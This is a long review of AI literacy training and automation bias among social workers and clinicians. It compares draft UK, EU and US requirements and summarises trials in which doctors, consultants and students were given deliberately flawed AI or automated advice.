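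The survey report contains no figure for how many respondents had received training, so it can't show whether US social workers are better prepared than their English colleagues. The 26.6% can't be used as the share without training, because the option combined training with understanding, and an untrained social worker who didn't see this as a problem had no reason to choose it.

The same report gives a lower figure, 9.8%, for respondents who said lack of training or understanding had prevented them from using AI. Borah and colleagues describe this as a share of respondents, who could choose several barriers. But the percentages for all the barriers add up to only about 93%, so they look more like shares of all the answers given. If so, more than 9.8% of respondents saw lack of training or understanding as a barrier.

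The survey is more informative about what training should cover. About a third of respondents used AI for correspondence and reports, and 29.1% for clinical documentation, but only 4.2% used predictive analytics for risk assessment. For most of these social workers, learning to check AI drafts would be more useful than learning to interpret risk scores. This may not hold in child protection, because more than half of the sample worked in clinical mental health. The agency, rather than the worker, also decides whether workers see risk scores, and 42.1% of those who answered a question about AI adoption had no role in such decisions.

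All of these figures are self-reported, and neither survey tested whether respondents could interpret an AI output. The figures therefore don't show whether a social worker with a certificate can read a risk score correctly.

### What social work courses may soon have to teach

Every social work course in England needs approval from Social Work England, which proposed new standards for those courses in June 2026. In its *Education and training standards consultation proposals* (2026), the standard on course content doesn't mention AI, but the attached guidance says a course "should" cover how social workers might use AI in practice and how to use it responsibly.

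The choice of verb is important. The regulator explains that it uses "should" and "must" for what providers need to do to meet a standard, and "may" or "could" for recommendations. It then lists what the AI teaching "could" include:

- risks such as bias and discrimination
- limitations and misrepresentation
- ethical use and its implications
- transparency and consent
- data protection and confidentiality

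Teaching about AI would therefore be expected, but each of these topics would remain optional. A course could focus on consent and confidentiality without ever showing students an incorrect AI output. Only "limitations" comes close to the skills a practitioner needs to judge a score or a draft note. The list omits automation bias and what a probability means.

Under other provisions in the draft, induction on a placement could include the agency's AI policy, and universities should check that placement providers have the necessary policies for students' health, wellbeing and risk, such as one on appropriate use of AI. Universities are also expected to help their own educators understand AI, and could set rules on students' use of it in assessments. These provisions would at least address the silence that the practice educators described.

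Social Work England's *Consultation on the introduction of readiness for professional practice guidance* proposes that students show competence across a general set of knowledge, skills and behaviours, with no separate test on AI. Universities would have to demonstrate how their courses match that set and how they monitor students' progress towards it.

None of this is in force. The consultation closed on 6 August 2026, and any changes need to go to the Secretary of State for Education. In its *Consultation on amendments to our education and training standards and guidance*, Social Work England proposes a start in autumn 2027 but warns that an independent review of the regulator may affect the outcome. It expects to publish its decision in spring 2027, according to its *Frequently asked questions*, although another of its pages gives autumn 2026. Until then, it will keep approving new courses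 against the 2021 standards. Even if the new standards start on time, a student who begins a three-year degree under them in autumn 2027 won't qualify until 2030.

### Guidance for people already in practice

Qualified social workers have to rely on their employers and professional bodies. The British Association of Social Workers (BASW), a membership organisation, was early to respond. Its *Generative AI and Social Work* (2025) is a short document that relates generative AI use to the association's code of ethics. BASW describes it as initial guidance and offers "points of reflection". The document covers biased outputs, data privacy breaches and misleading information, according to *First practice guidance for AI in social work warns of bias*, a report in the trade publication Community Care. BASW also called on regulators and employers to issue their own clear guidance, so it evidently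 didn't consider its document sufficient.

BASW has also run an online introduction to AI literacy, taught by its guidance's main author. AI literacy means knowing how AI systems work, where they fail and how to judge their output. The session costs members £22.80, and employers can commission it for their staff. It lasts an hour and a half, which is enough time to explain what a hallucination is but probably not to give people much practice at finding one in a long case note.

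In September 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care published *Using AI in adult social care* (2026), which introduces care providers to tools ranging from care planning software to chatbots. In November the Department for Education, jointly with the health department, published *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), which is aimed mainly at local authorities in England and includes a quick guide for practitioners. The two departments describe this guidance as foundational and expect more resources to build on it. It is non-statutory, so it doesn't create a new legal duty to train anyone. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that practitioners are fully accountable for their use of AI tools despite a lack of training and guidance, in research covered by Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026).

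A different regulator, the Health and Care Professions Council (HCPC), oversees psychologists and several other health professions in the UK. It has no guidance specific to AI, according to Bromley's *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, a page of local procedures last updated in April 2026. Practitioners have to apply its general standards, including one on adapting their approach when new technologies arise. The HCPC's revised standards for training courses take effect in September 2027, according to its *Consultation on revisions to the standards of education and training* (2025).

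In the United States, social workers' main obligation comes from the NASW's code of ethics, which requires them to practise within their competence. Borah and colleagues argue that a social worker who uses AI without understanding its limits, data sources or risks of bias may be breaching this requirement. That reading is sensible but demanding. However, the code leaves social workers to judge their own competence, and people who misunderstand a tool often don't realise it. Borah and colleagues want the NASW to write AI guidance for the whole profession, and they support adding AI literacy to the accreditation standards for US social work degrees.

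Other American health bodies have gone somewhat further. In 2025 the American Psychological Association published ethical guidance on AI for health service psychologists, covering consent, bias, data security and human oversight. Borah and colleagues describe it as a model. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, issued guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. Staff education and training is one of its seven elements, but the guidance is voluntary.

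### Legal duties to train and oversee

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most explicit law on the subject. It distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system or put it on the market, from deployers, who use it in their work. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool is a deployer.

Article 4 of the 2024 text requires providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that staff who operate AI systems have "a sufficient level of AI literacy". They must consider what the staff already know, the context of use, and the people the system will affect. This duty has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers all AI systems, so it would include one that only drafts notes. The Act doesn't define "sufficient", but the European Commission says in its published answers about the article that staff don't need a certificate and employers can keep an internal record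 of training instead.

Article 14 covers human oversight and applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limitations, interpret their output correctly, and disregard or override it. The overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article defines as "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output.

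This is unusually close to what the research recommends, but the duty falls on the provider, who could try to meet it with a warning in the manual. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight of a high-risk system to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". Together, the two articles imply that a hospital should train its overseers to resist automation bias, but they don't specify how to train them or how well they must resist it.

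Whether a social work tool is high-risk under the Act depends on its use, although Borah and colleagues list social services AI as high-risk. The Act's list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, and systems for emergency patient triage. AI in medical devices can also qualify, by a separate route. The list doesn't name child protection screening, so lawyers could dispute whether it covers a score like Colorado's. A scribe that only drafts notes would probably fall outside the list.

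The dates are also not fully settled. Under the 2024 text, most of the high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026, including Articles 14 and 26 for the listed systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these rules, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for those systems. It also proposed replacing employers' duty under Article 4 with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage AI literacy. Employers planning training around these articles should check the amended text of the Act first.

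The Act mostly doesn't apply directly to the social workers in the surveys above, because it doesn't govern an English council or an American county using a tool in its own country. Borah and colleagues include it because companies that sell assessment tools and electronic records in Europe will have to comply with it, and may sell the same products in the United States.

American law is more fragmented. Borah and colleagues cite an analysis of state legislation on AI in mental health, which found that legislators had introduced hundreds of bills but passed relatively few, and that many lacked detail on mental health. Borah and colleagues also interpret two memoranda from the White House's budget office as requiring AI literacy in proportion to a system's risk. The 2024 memorandum called for periodic training on the particular AI product and how staff use it. A 2025 memorandum has replaced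 it. Both apply to federal agencies, so they affect a social worker at the Department of Veterans Affairs but not one in private practice.

### How the requirements compare

The table compares the documents on who has to train, what they have to teach, how people show competence, and whether the training has to be about a particular tool.

| Document | Who must act | Content | Proof of competence | Specific to the tool? |
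|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Work England, draft course guidance | Universities and other course providers, for all students | Possible uses of AI and responsible use, with optional topics | The course's general assessments | No |
| HCPC general standards | Each practitioner | Undefined for AI | Nothing specific to AI | No |
| NASW code of ethics, as Borah and colleagues read it | Each social worker | Limits, data sources and risks of bias | Left to the social worker's judgement | By implication |
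| US budget office memoranda | Federal agencies, for staff who use AI | Literacy in proportion to risk | Left to the agency | Yes, in the 2024 version |
| EU AI Act, Article 4 (2024 text) | Providers and deployers, for staff who operate AI | "Sufficient" literacy, otherwise undefined | An internal record is enough | Partly, since the context of use counts |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Providers, through design; deployers, for people who oversee high-risk systems | Capacities and limitations, interpretation, automation bias | Undefined | In effect, yes |

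The HCPC's standards and Article 4 specify almost nothing about what training should cover, and Social Work England's draft only lists options. Articles 14 and 26 come closest to describing the ability to interpret an output, but neither sets a minimum level of skill.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the content of training open, because AI tools change faster than regulators can revise their standards, and detailed rules about risk scores would do little to help the many social workers who mainly use AI to write. But the basic questions to ask about an output don't go out of date, and a regulator could require training to cover them without naming any technology. Employers could then teach the answers for each tool, which universities can't do for software their students haven't used yet.

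These requirements are weaker on proof of competence. Social Work England notes in its draft that a multiple-choice exam can reliably test theoretical knowledge but is a poor way to assess the behaviours needed for practice. An attendance record is an even poorer way to assess them. An employer who wants to know whether staff can tell right AI suggestions from wrong ones has to test them on both.

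## Do clinicians taught about AI still follow its errors?

Wrong AI advice can mislead doctors even after 20 hours of training on AI, which is about thirteen times as long as BASW's session for social workers. The main evidence is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (NEJM AI, 2026), a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the result can't show whether the training helped.

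### The trial of flawed advice

The course covered what LLMs can do, how to write prompts for them, and how to evaluate their output critically. Afterwards, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their ordinary reference sources and could choose to read a recommendation from GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT at the time. Half the doctors, chosen at random, got the recommendations unaltered, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to the trial's registry entry, reproduced in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should be able to identify them.

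For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with findings for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

| | Error-free advice (22 doctors) | Errors in three of six cases (22 doctors) | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
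| Accuracy of the diagnosis chosen as most likely | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

(The adjusted differences come from a statistical model, so they don't exactly match the gaps between the averages.)

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If the doctors in that group did as well on their three cases with sound advice as the other group did overall (85%), their reasoning score on the three cases with wrong advice must have averaged about 62% to give an overall average of roughly 73%. The same calculation for the most likely diagnosis also gives about 62%. On that assumption, wrong recommendations lowered reasoning scores by about 23 points and diagnostic accuracy by about 29 points.

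NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The errors could have affected only those participants, so dividing the 14.0-point effect by 0.7 gives them an average loss of 20 points, or about 40 points on each flawed case. This is a rough estimate, because a doctor may have consulted ChatGPT for some cases and not others.

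The two results in the table also overlap, because the most likely diagnosis counts towards the "reasoning" score. According to MedPath, it was worth up to 18 points and each other item no more than 1. If the graders marked one supporting and one opposing finding for each diagnosis, the maximum was 30 points, and the most likely diagnosis made up 60% of the score. The rest of the answer would have averaged about 77% with error-free advice and 69% with flawed advice. An earlier plan, in the AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave the most likely diagnosis only 2 points. Under that plan, the unadjusted gap in reasoning scores would probably have been nearer 8 points than 12. Participants given flawed advice would still have scored lower, but the size of the gap depends a good deal on the weight given to the final diagnosis.

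### What the trial can't show about training

Qazi and colleagues showed that automation bias can persist after a fairly long course, but without a comparison group of untrained doctors, they couldn't tell whether the course reduced it. The trained doctors lost 14 points when given flawed advice. Untrained doctors given the same advice might have lost 28 points, which would mean the course halved the damage, or 14, which would mean it made no difference. They might also have lost only 7, which would mean the course made things worse, perhaps by making doctors more comfortable with ChatGPT. The results fit all three possibilities equally well. Sánchez likewise concludes that the trial neither estimates the effect of training nor shows that training is ineffective.

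The trial also had no group working without AI, so the 14-point difference mixes two effects. Good advice presumably raised one group's scores, and bad advice may have lowered the other's. If these doctors would have scored 62% on the flawed cases unaided, the wrong recommendations did them no harm, but if they would have scored 80%, the harm was serious. A hospital deciding whether to introduce a tool needs to know which is closer to the truth.

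It's also unclear how well the result applies to ordinary work. Half of the recommendations the second group received were wrong, which is probably far more than a doctor would see with a good current model. That gave the doctors more chances to be misled but also more reason to become suspicious. A tool that is seldom wrong would do less harm overall, but a doctor might be less likely to catch any particular error.

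A course on AI might do little to prevent errors like these. A doctor who knows that LLMs can hallucinate has a reason to check a recommendation, but still needs medical knowledge to see that a diagnosis is wrong. Sánchez suggests that checking an open-ended diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently, whereas an endoscopist can check a flagged spot just by looking at it. He presents this as a hypothesis that no trial has tested. He also notes that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do, and that interventions aimed only at reducing bias have had inconsistent results. If he is right, training in the clinical subject could protect against these errors better than training in AI.

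Researchers often recommend AI training without having tested it. Leroy and colleagues, for example, conclude that their autism tool will work best alongside AI literacy training that reduces automation bias. None of their participants had formal education in AI, so the study does not show whether such training would have helped them.

### Would wrong advice from a colleague do the same harm?

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that wrong information from a colleague also harms a doctor's reasoning. They argued that a drop in scores after bad advice doesn't show that doctors are especially vulnerable to AI errors, and that the aim should be calibrated trust, which matches the reliability of the advice.

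The trial can't show whether the source of the advice mattered, because it had no third group of doctors who got the same wrong recommendations but believed a colleague had written them. Sánchez cites an experiment that made a similar comparison, attributing identical incorrect advice to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases, which supports the objection.

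But the objection doesn't rule out automation bias, since people can defer too readily to machines even if they defer just as readily to colleagues. The more serious problem is that the trial measured the doctors' answers and not how they looked for and weighed evidence. A doctor who checked the recommendation carefully and still found it convincing would have lost the same marks as one who copied it.

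What training should cover depends on why doctors defer to AI. If they defer because it is AI, teaching them how LLMs work and fail might correct a mistaken belief. If they defer to any confident, well-written opinion, they probably need practice in checking advice from any source. There is still reason to worry more about AI, because a tool used across a hospital can give everyone the same wrong answer, while a mistaken colleague misleads only the few people who ask her.

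Calibrated trust means much the same as appropriate reliance. What it requires depends on whether the doctor's own judgement was right, as well as whether the AI was.

| Doctor's own judgement | AI advice | What the doctor should do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Keep the answer | Needless doubt |
| Right | Wrong | Reject the advice | Over-reliance: a right answer becomes wrong |
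| Wrong | Right | Accept the advice | Under-reliance: a wrong answer stays wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong | Look for more evidence | If the two agree, the doctor may take this as confirmation |

To sort cases into these rows, researchers have to record what the doctor thought before seeing the advice. Qazi and colleagues scored only the final answers, so their results can't show how many doctors abandoned a correct diagnosis and how many never had one. The results also can't show whether the doctors' trust was well calibrated, because a doctor who followed ChatGPT on every case could have had the same score on the flawed cases as one who followed it only when it seemed sound.

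In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians gave 736 answers, first unaided and then with an LLM's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician had been wrong and the LLM was right, the physician switched to the correct answer 64.3% of the time.

That average combines very different results for answers with and without convincing sources. The LLM cited sources, and the physicians rated whether each one supported its answer. They followed 77% of the correct recommendations when they thought a source supported them, compared with 34% when they didn't, but they also followed 65% of the incorrect ones, compared with 8%. Their ability to tell good advice from bad, measured by d′, was therefore lower with a supporting citation (0.35) than without one (about 1.0). The citations may not have caused all of this difference,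 because a physician who already found an answer persuasive was probably more inclined to rate its source as supportive. Still, the result matters for training that tells clinicians to "check the sources", because these physicians did look at the sources and often followed the wrong answer anyway.

### Does training explain why some doctors gain from AI?

Another trial by the same university group had a much more encouraging result. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes how the group randomly assigned 60 Pakistani physicians who had taken AI training to use conventional resources either alone or with GPT-4o. The 58 who finished had 75 minutes to complete up to six vignettes. Those with GPT-4o scored 71.4% on average, compared with 42.6% for those without it, and both groups spent nearly the same time on each case.

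An earlier American trial found almost no benefit (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*). It tested 50 physicians at the end of 2023, when LLMs were still new to many of them. Eight had never used one, and another 21 had used one only once or less than once a month.

| | Goh and colleagues | Trial with 60 AI-trained physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | November to December 2023 | December 2024 to May 2025 |
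| Country | United States | Pakistan |
| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| Time allowed | 60 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Score with conventional resources only | 74% (median) | 42.6% (mean) |
| Score with the LLM as well | 76% (median) | 71.4% (mean) |
| Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) | 2 points (−4 to 8) | 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2) |
| Score of the LLM alone | 92% (median) | About 83% |

Training may not explain the difference between a gain of 2 points and one of 27.5. The Pakistani trial's abstract hints that it does, stating that the results underscore "the critical need for AI education". *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 study of AI advice during simulated appointments, also cites recent work suggesting that LLMs may help more when paired with AI literacy training.

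The trial wasn't designed to test this. Its registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), specifies that all participants would have at least ten hours of training and that only access to the LLM would differ between the groups. The 27.5 points therefore measure what the LLM added for trained physicians. How much it would have added for untrained physicians in the same hospitals is unknown.

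Comparing the two trials doesn't isolate the effect of the AI course, because the trials differed in many other ways. Physicians using AI in Pakistan scored slightly lower than those using it in the United States. The gain from AI was larger in Pakistan because the physicians without it scored over 30 points lower than their American counterparts. That gap could reflect the physicians' experience, their specialties, the reference sources they normally use, the choice of cases or the strictness of the graders. These factors are unrelated to the AI course, which both groups in the Pakistani trial had taken.

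A better argument for training comes from how much of the LLM's advantage physicians gained by using it. In Pakistan, the LLM alone scored about 40 points higher than physicians without it, and giving physicians access closed roughly 70% of that gap. In the American trial, the gap was 18 points, and access closed only about a ninth of it. The trained physicians in Pakistan were evidently much better at getting the LLM's knowledge into their answers, and a course on prompting might well help with that.

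Simple deference would produce the same pattern. A physician who copied the LLM's answer in 70% of cases, chosen at random, would close about 70% of the gap and also copy about 70% of the LLM's errors. The physicians weren't all copying, since they outperformed the AI in 31% of cases, according to LUMS. Qazi says these cases involved red flags and contextual factors that the AI seems to have missed. But the LLM alone still beat the assisted physicians by 11.5 points, so on average they lost more by departing from its answers than they gained. More deference raises scores when the LLM is this much stronger than its users, but the trial with seeded errors shows that deference hurts performance when the advice is bad.

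Doctors can also benefit from an LLM without taking a course on it. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same vignettes and scoring as Goh and colleagues, with 70 American clinicians and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its own analysis with the clinician's. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 85% when they saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and 82% when they saw it afterwards. Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the earlier trial to this collaborative setup. This comparison is much closer than the one with Pakistan, because clinicians without AI scored almost the same in both American trials. However, about 39% of the clinicians in the newer trial used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16% in Goh's, so they may have learned something about it on their own.

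### Trained and untrained people facing the same wrong advice

The closest thing to a proper test of training comes from management consulting. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, published in 2026, reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of prompt engineering (how to write effective instructions for an LLM). About half of the consultants did tasks that GPT-4 was good at. The others worked on a brand strategy case that the researchers chose because AI was likely to get it wrong.

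| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on the brand strategy case | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time on that case | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Rated coherence of the answer to that case | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
| Rated quality on tasks that suited GPT-4 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |

Unlike the Lahore trial, this experiment had both an untrained group and a group without AI. GPT-4 lowered accuracy on the brand strategy case by about 14 points. People who also received the overview scored about 11 points lower still, although they worked faster and wrote more coherent answers. The exact percentages of correct answers come from a summary by Harvard D^3, a research institute at Harvard Business School.

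The 11-point difference might be chance. With 119 people in one group and 125 in the other, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 point in favour of the overview to 22 points against it. But on the other tasks, people with the overview produced slightly better work than people with GPT-4 alone. This suggests that the overview may have made consultants rely more on GPT-4 in general, which would have helped them where the model was good and hurt them where it was bad. The worker in the earlier example, whose employer warned her about AI mistakes, followed less of the AI's advice, both good and bad. The consultants may have followed more of both, and neither she nor they had learned to tell the two apart.

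The experiment shows that training can't be assumed to be harmless. However, its short lesson in prompting is very different from a 20-hour course that includes critical evaluation, and a consultant's brand strategy case isn't much like a diagnosis or a child protection referral. Many AI courses spend time on prompting because it makes the tools more useful. If a course teaches staff to prompt well but not to check the output properly, they could make more mistakes than before.

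No published trial seems to have made the same comparison with clinicians or social workers, randomly assigning some to AI training and then testing everyone on a mixture of right and wrong advice. In the closest recent studies, all participants had AI training. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations before using a web application with an AI chatbot. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which tested on-screen accuracy ratings, enrolled only AI-trained physicians. Nobody yet knows whether a general course on AI makes a clinician or social worker less likely to follow a wrong suggestion.

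## Does practising on cases teach people when to disagree with AI?

Besides telling people that AI makes mistakes, training can let them use a tool on practice cases and find out afterwards where it was wrong, so that they learn from experience when to reject its advice. The clearest evidence that this can work comes from a research group in Berlin, which tested it on engineering students looking after a simulated spacecraft.

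### Meeting a machine's failures in training

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes an experiment in which 24 students supervised a spacecraft's life support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and graphs.

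The students first learned to find and fix faults by hand, and then practised with the aid on ten faults. The experimenters warned all of them that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid worked perfectly during practice. For the other half, it gave no alarm for two of the ten faults, and the experimenters told these students which faults they had caught.

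The test that followed lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled 11 correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

| Failure in the test | Error measured | Students who had only been warned | Students who had met missed alarms in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First missed alarm | Omission | 80% | 18% |
| Second missed alarm | Omission | 22% | 18% |
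| Wrong diagnosis | Commission | About 74% | About 74% |

At the first missed alarm, practice with failures made a large difference. The groups were tiny (the percentages fit 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11), but the gap is too big to put down to chance. By the second missed alarm, the warned students had caught up, presumably because they had now experienced a failure too. So people can learn the same lesson from a failure in real use as from one in training, but only after it has had a chance to do harm, and only if they notice it. In the simulation, a missed fault soon pushed the oxygen or pressure out of range, whereas a child whom a tool fails to flag may go unnoticed for months.

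The last row matters most for the design of training. By the time the wrong diagnosis appeared, the aid had failed to raise the alarm at least twice for every student, yet about three quarters of them followed its diagnosis. They had learned to distrust the aid when it raised no alarm, but not when it gave a diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment by the group with the opposite result: students who met wrong diagnoses in practice later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been warned, but didn't monitor the system more closely when the aid raised no alarm.

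Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function a tool has. If this also applies to software that drafts case notes, someone who has practised only on notes with invented statements may still not notice when a note leaves something out.

In a larger experiment focused on wrong diagnoses, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010, *Misuse of automation*) gave 88 students the same kind of task and warning. Half of the students got a wrong diagnosis at the start, and all of them got one at the end, after either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen a wrong diagnosis before followed the final one (20.4%), compared with 2 of the 44 who had (4.5%). The number of correct diagnoses beforehand made no significant difference.

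The students' trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. But they continued to check its diagnoses more thoroughly, opening 97.4% of the data they needed to check each one, compared with 92.0% among students who had seen no failure. A trust questionnaire alone would have suggested that the training had stopped having an effect.

However, checking the data is not always enough. Five of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis had opened all the data that contradicted it. Four of the five couldn't correctly recall what they had seen, and three of those four remembered the nitrogen flow as normal when it had been far too low. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". It is a problem for any training that teaches people to open the source record, because a supervisor who looked only at the log of these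 students' clicks would have thought they had checked the data properly.

These results seem to conflict with the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Manzey co-wrote the review and worked on both experiments. The findings are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate", since exposure to failures reduced errors without eliminating them. Unlike many practitioners, the students had also learned to diagnose every fault without the aid, and were always a few clicks from the data that would show whether it was right.

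### Practising when nobody knows the right answer

Every fault on the spacecraft had a correct diagnosis, so the experimenters could tell who had been wrong to follow the aid. Appropriate reliance can only be measured against known correct answers, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines it in terms of them. That definition is hard to apply to a decision about whether to investigate a family.

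Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Training Towards Critical Use* that scoring people's reliance on AI requires a ground truth, meaning a recorded outcome that matches both what the model predicts and what the decision-maker is trying to achieve. Child maltreatment screening has no such outcome. The Allegheny County model predicts long-term proxies for harm, while the county's call screeners focus on whether a child is safe now.

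Suppose a child with no agency history gets a low score, but the caller describes a fresh burn. The screener overrides the score and sends an investigator, the family gets help, and two years later the records show no removal to foster care. Judged by the model's target, the screener was wrong to override the score, although her decision may have kept the child safe.

Kawakami and colleagues therefore propose a different aim for training, which they call critical use: weighing an AI prediction against information that the person has and the model lacks. The standard applies to how someone reaches a decision, so a screener can meet it while agreeing with the score, if she has considered the allegation and found nothing in it that changes her mind. A screener who dismisses every score because she dislikes algorithms doesn't meet it, even when she is right.

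The idea grew out of research with the Allegheny screeners. Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI*, sketched two training exercises for them. In the first, workers guess what score the model will give a case and then see how close they were. Each guess has a definite right answer, and the exercise can teach workers what affects the score without implying that the score is correct. In the second, workers see the model's predictions for real historical cases, make screening decisions and get immediate feedback.

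The trouble with the second exercise is deciding what the feedback should be. If trainers mark each decision by whether the predicted event happened, workers will learn to act like the model. That would defeat the purpose of having a person make the decision. Kawakami and colleagues wanted workers to help define better measures, closer to their own aims, before anyone built the training. (They did not intend to produce a finished course for the Allegheny tool, and expected that workers might want a fundamentally different tool.)

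The 2023 experiment, which was randomised and run online, tested whether practice can teach critical use. Participants practised AI-assisted screening at an accelerated pace, on cases where their decisions affected no real family. Novices came to disagree with the AI in patterns similar to those of experienced workers. When explaining their decisions, they used the written narrative of each case, which the model did not have, to say when they would or wouldn't rely on its prediction.

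This experiment is the most relevant to social work, and its best evidence is in the explanations. People who had only become more suspicious of the AI would not have needed the narratives. Still, people can come up with an explanation after making up their minds, and information the model lacks, such as a caller's tone of voice, isn't necessarily a good reason to override a score.

### Does resembling experienced workers mean deciding well?

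When no outcome can settle who was right, professions usually rely on the judgement of experienced members. This is a reasonable starting point, because experienced screeners know what the law allows and have seen how similar cases turned out. They also override scores for reasons the model couldn't have accounted for.

But experienced workers can share the same mistakes. If the Colorado teams' higher investigation rates for Black children reflected bias, a novice who learned from those teams when to disagree with a model might learn the bias too. A trainee who imitated the trained clinicians in the autism study would have learned to reject a good deal of sound advice.

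Researchers can test whether overriding a score protects children by using an outside measure of harm, such as the hospital records that Grimon and Mills used. This test needs thousands of cases because serious injuries are rare, so it can't give one trainee feedback on an afternoon's practice. Resembling experienced workers is therefore a fair sign that novices have learned something, but it doesn't show whether they would keep more children safe.

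Some child protection training teaches novices to see cases as experienced practitioners do, without involving AI. In *How can we help novice child protection social workers to see situations*, Whittaker, Moser and colleagues report a randomised trial of one such method, ShadowBox, which uses pre-recorded video feedback. Accuracy rose from 31% to 75% with the training, and from 32% to 63% in the control group. Only about 13 points of the 44-point gain can therefore be attributed to the method, because the control group gained 31 points without it.

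### Why the same feedback can help one person and harm another

When a question does have a right answer, feedback shows people how good the AI is and how good they are. Learning how good they are can have unexpected effects. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) studied the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who are bad at a task to overrate themselves at it. The 249 online participants answered each multiple-choice logic question alone, saw the AI's advice, and could then change their answer.

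Participants answered two batches of six questions, and the AI was right on four in each batch. Between the batches, they answered four more questions, on which the AI was right twice. The tutorial groups were shown the correct answer to each of these four questions and, for any they had got wrong, an explanation of why the correct answer was right and theirs was not. Everyone else saw the same AI advice on these four questions, including the wrong advice, but got no feedback.

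After each batch, participants estimated how many questions they answered correctly. Those who overrated themselves relied less on the AI and so missed good advice. The tutorial made these estimates more accurate, and participants who had overrated themselves then relied on the AI more appropriately. Those who had underrated themselves then relied on it less appropriately and answered fewer questions correctly. Across all participants, the improvement in appropriate reliance was not statistically significant.

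He and colleagues suggest that participants who had underrated themselves realised this and wrongly concluded that they were better than the AI. People also tend to lose confidence in an algorithm quickly after seeing it make a mistake, and the tutorial showed participants two of the AI's mistakes.

Regression to the mean may explain part of this. He and colleagues judged the tutorial by comparing people before and after it. Someone who thinks she got four questions right but got only two counts as an overrater, though she may just have been unlucky. Her luck will probably be more ordinary in the next batch, so her score will tend to rise even without the tutorial. An underrater's score will tend to fall for the same reason. Luck matters a lot with only six questions, and only two on which the AI was wrong. Both changes were in the direction that regression to the mean would produce, so the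 tutorial may have helped and harmed people less than it seems.

Other experiments support the simpler point that people need feedback to learn from practice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who saw the correct answers adjusted their reliance on an LLM to its accuracy within a few rounds. The researchers then ran a second experiment without feedback, because people mostly ask LLMs about things they don't know, and may learn the correct answer late or never. They expected participants to find it harder to tell a helpful model from an unhelpful one.

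Even with feedback, people learn how often a model is right more easily than they learn which of its answers are wrong. Learning how often it is right makes them more or less likely to follow all its answers, right or wrong, as with the worker whose employer warned her about AI mistakes. To learn which answers are wrong, they need to notice what the wrong answers have in common.

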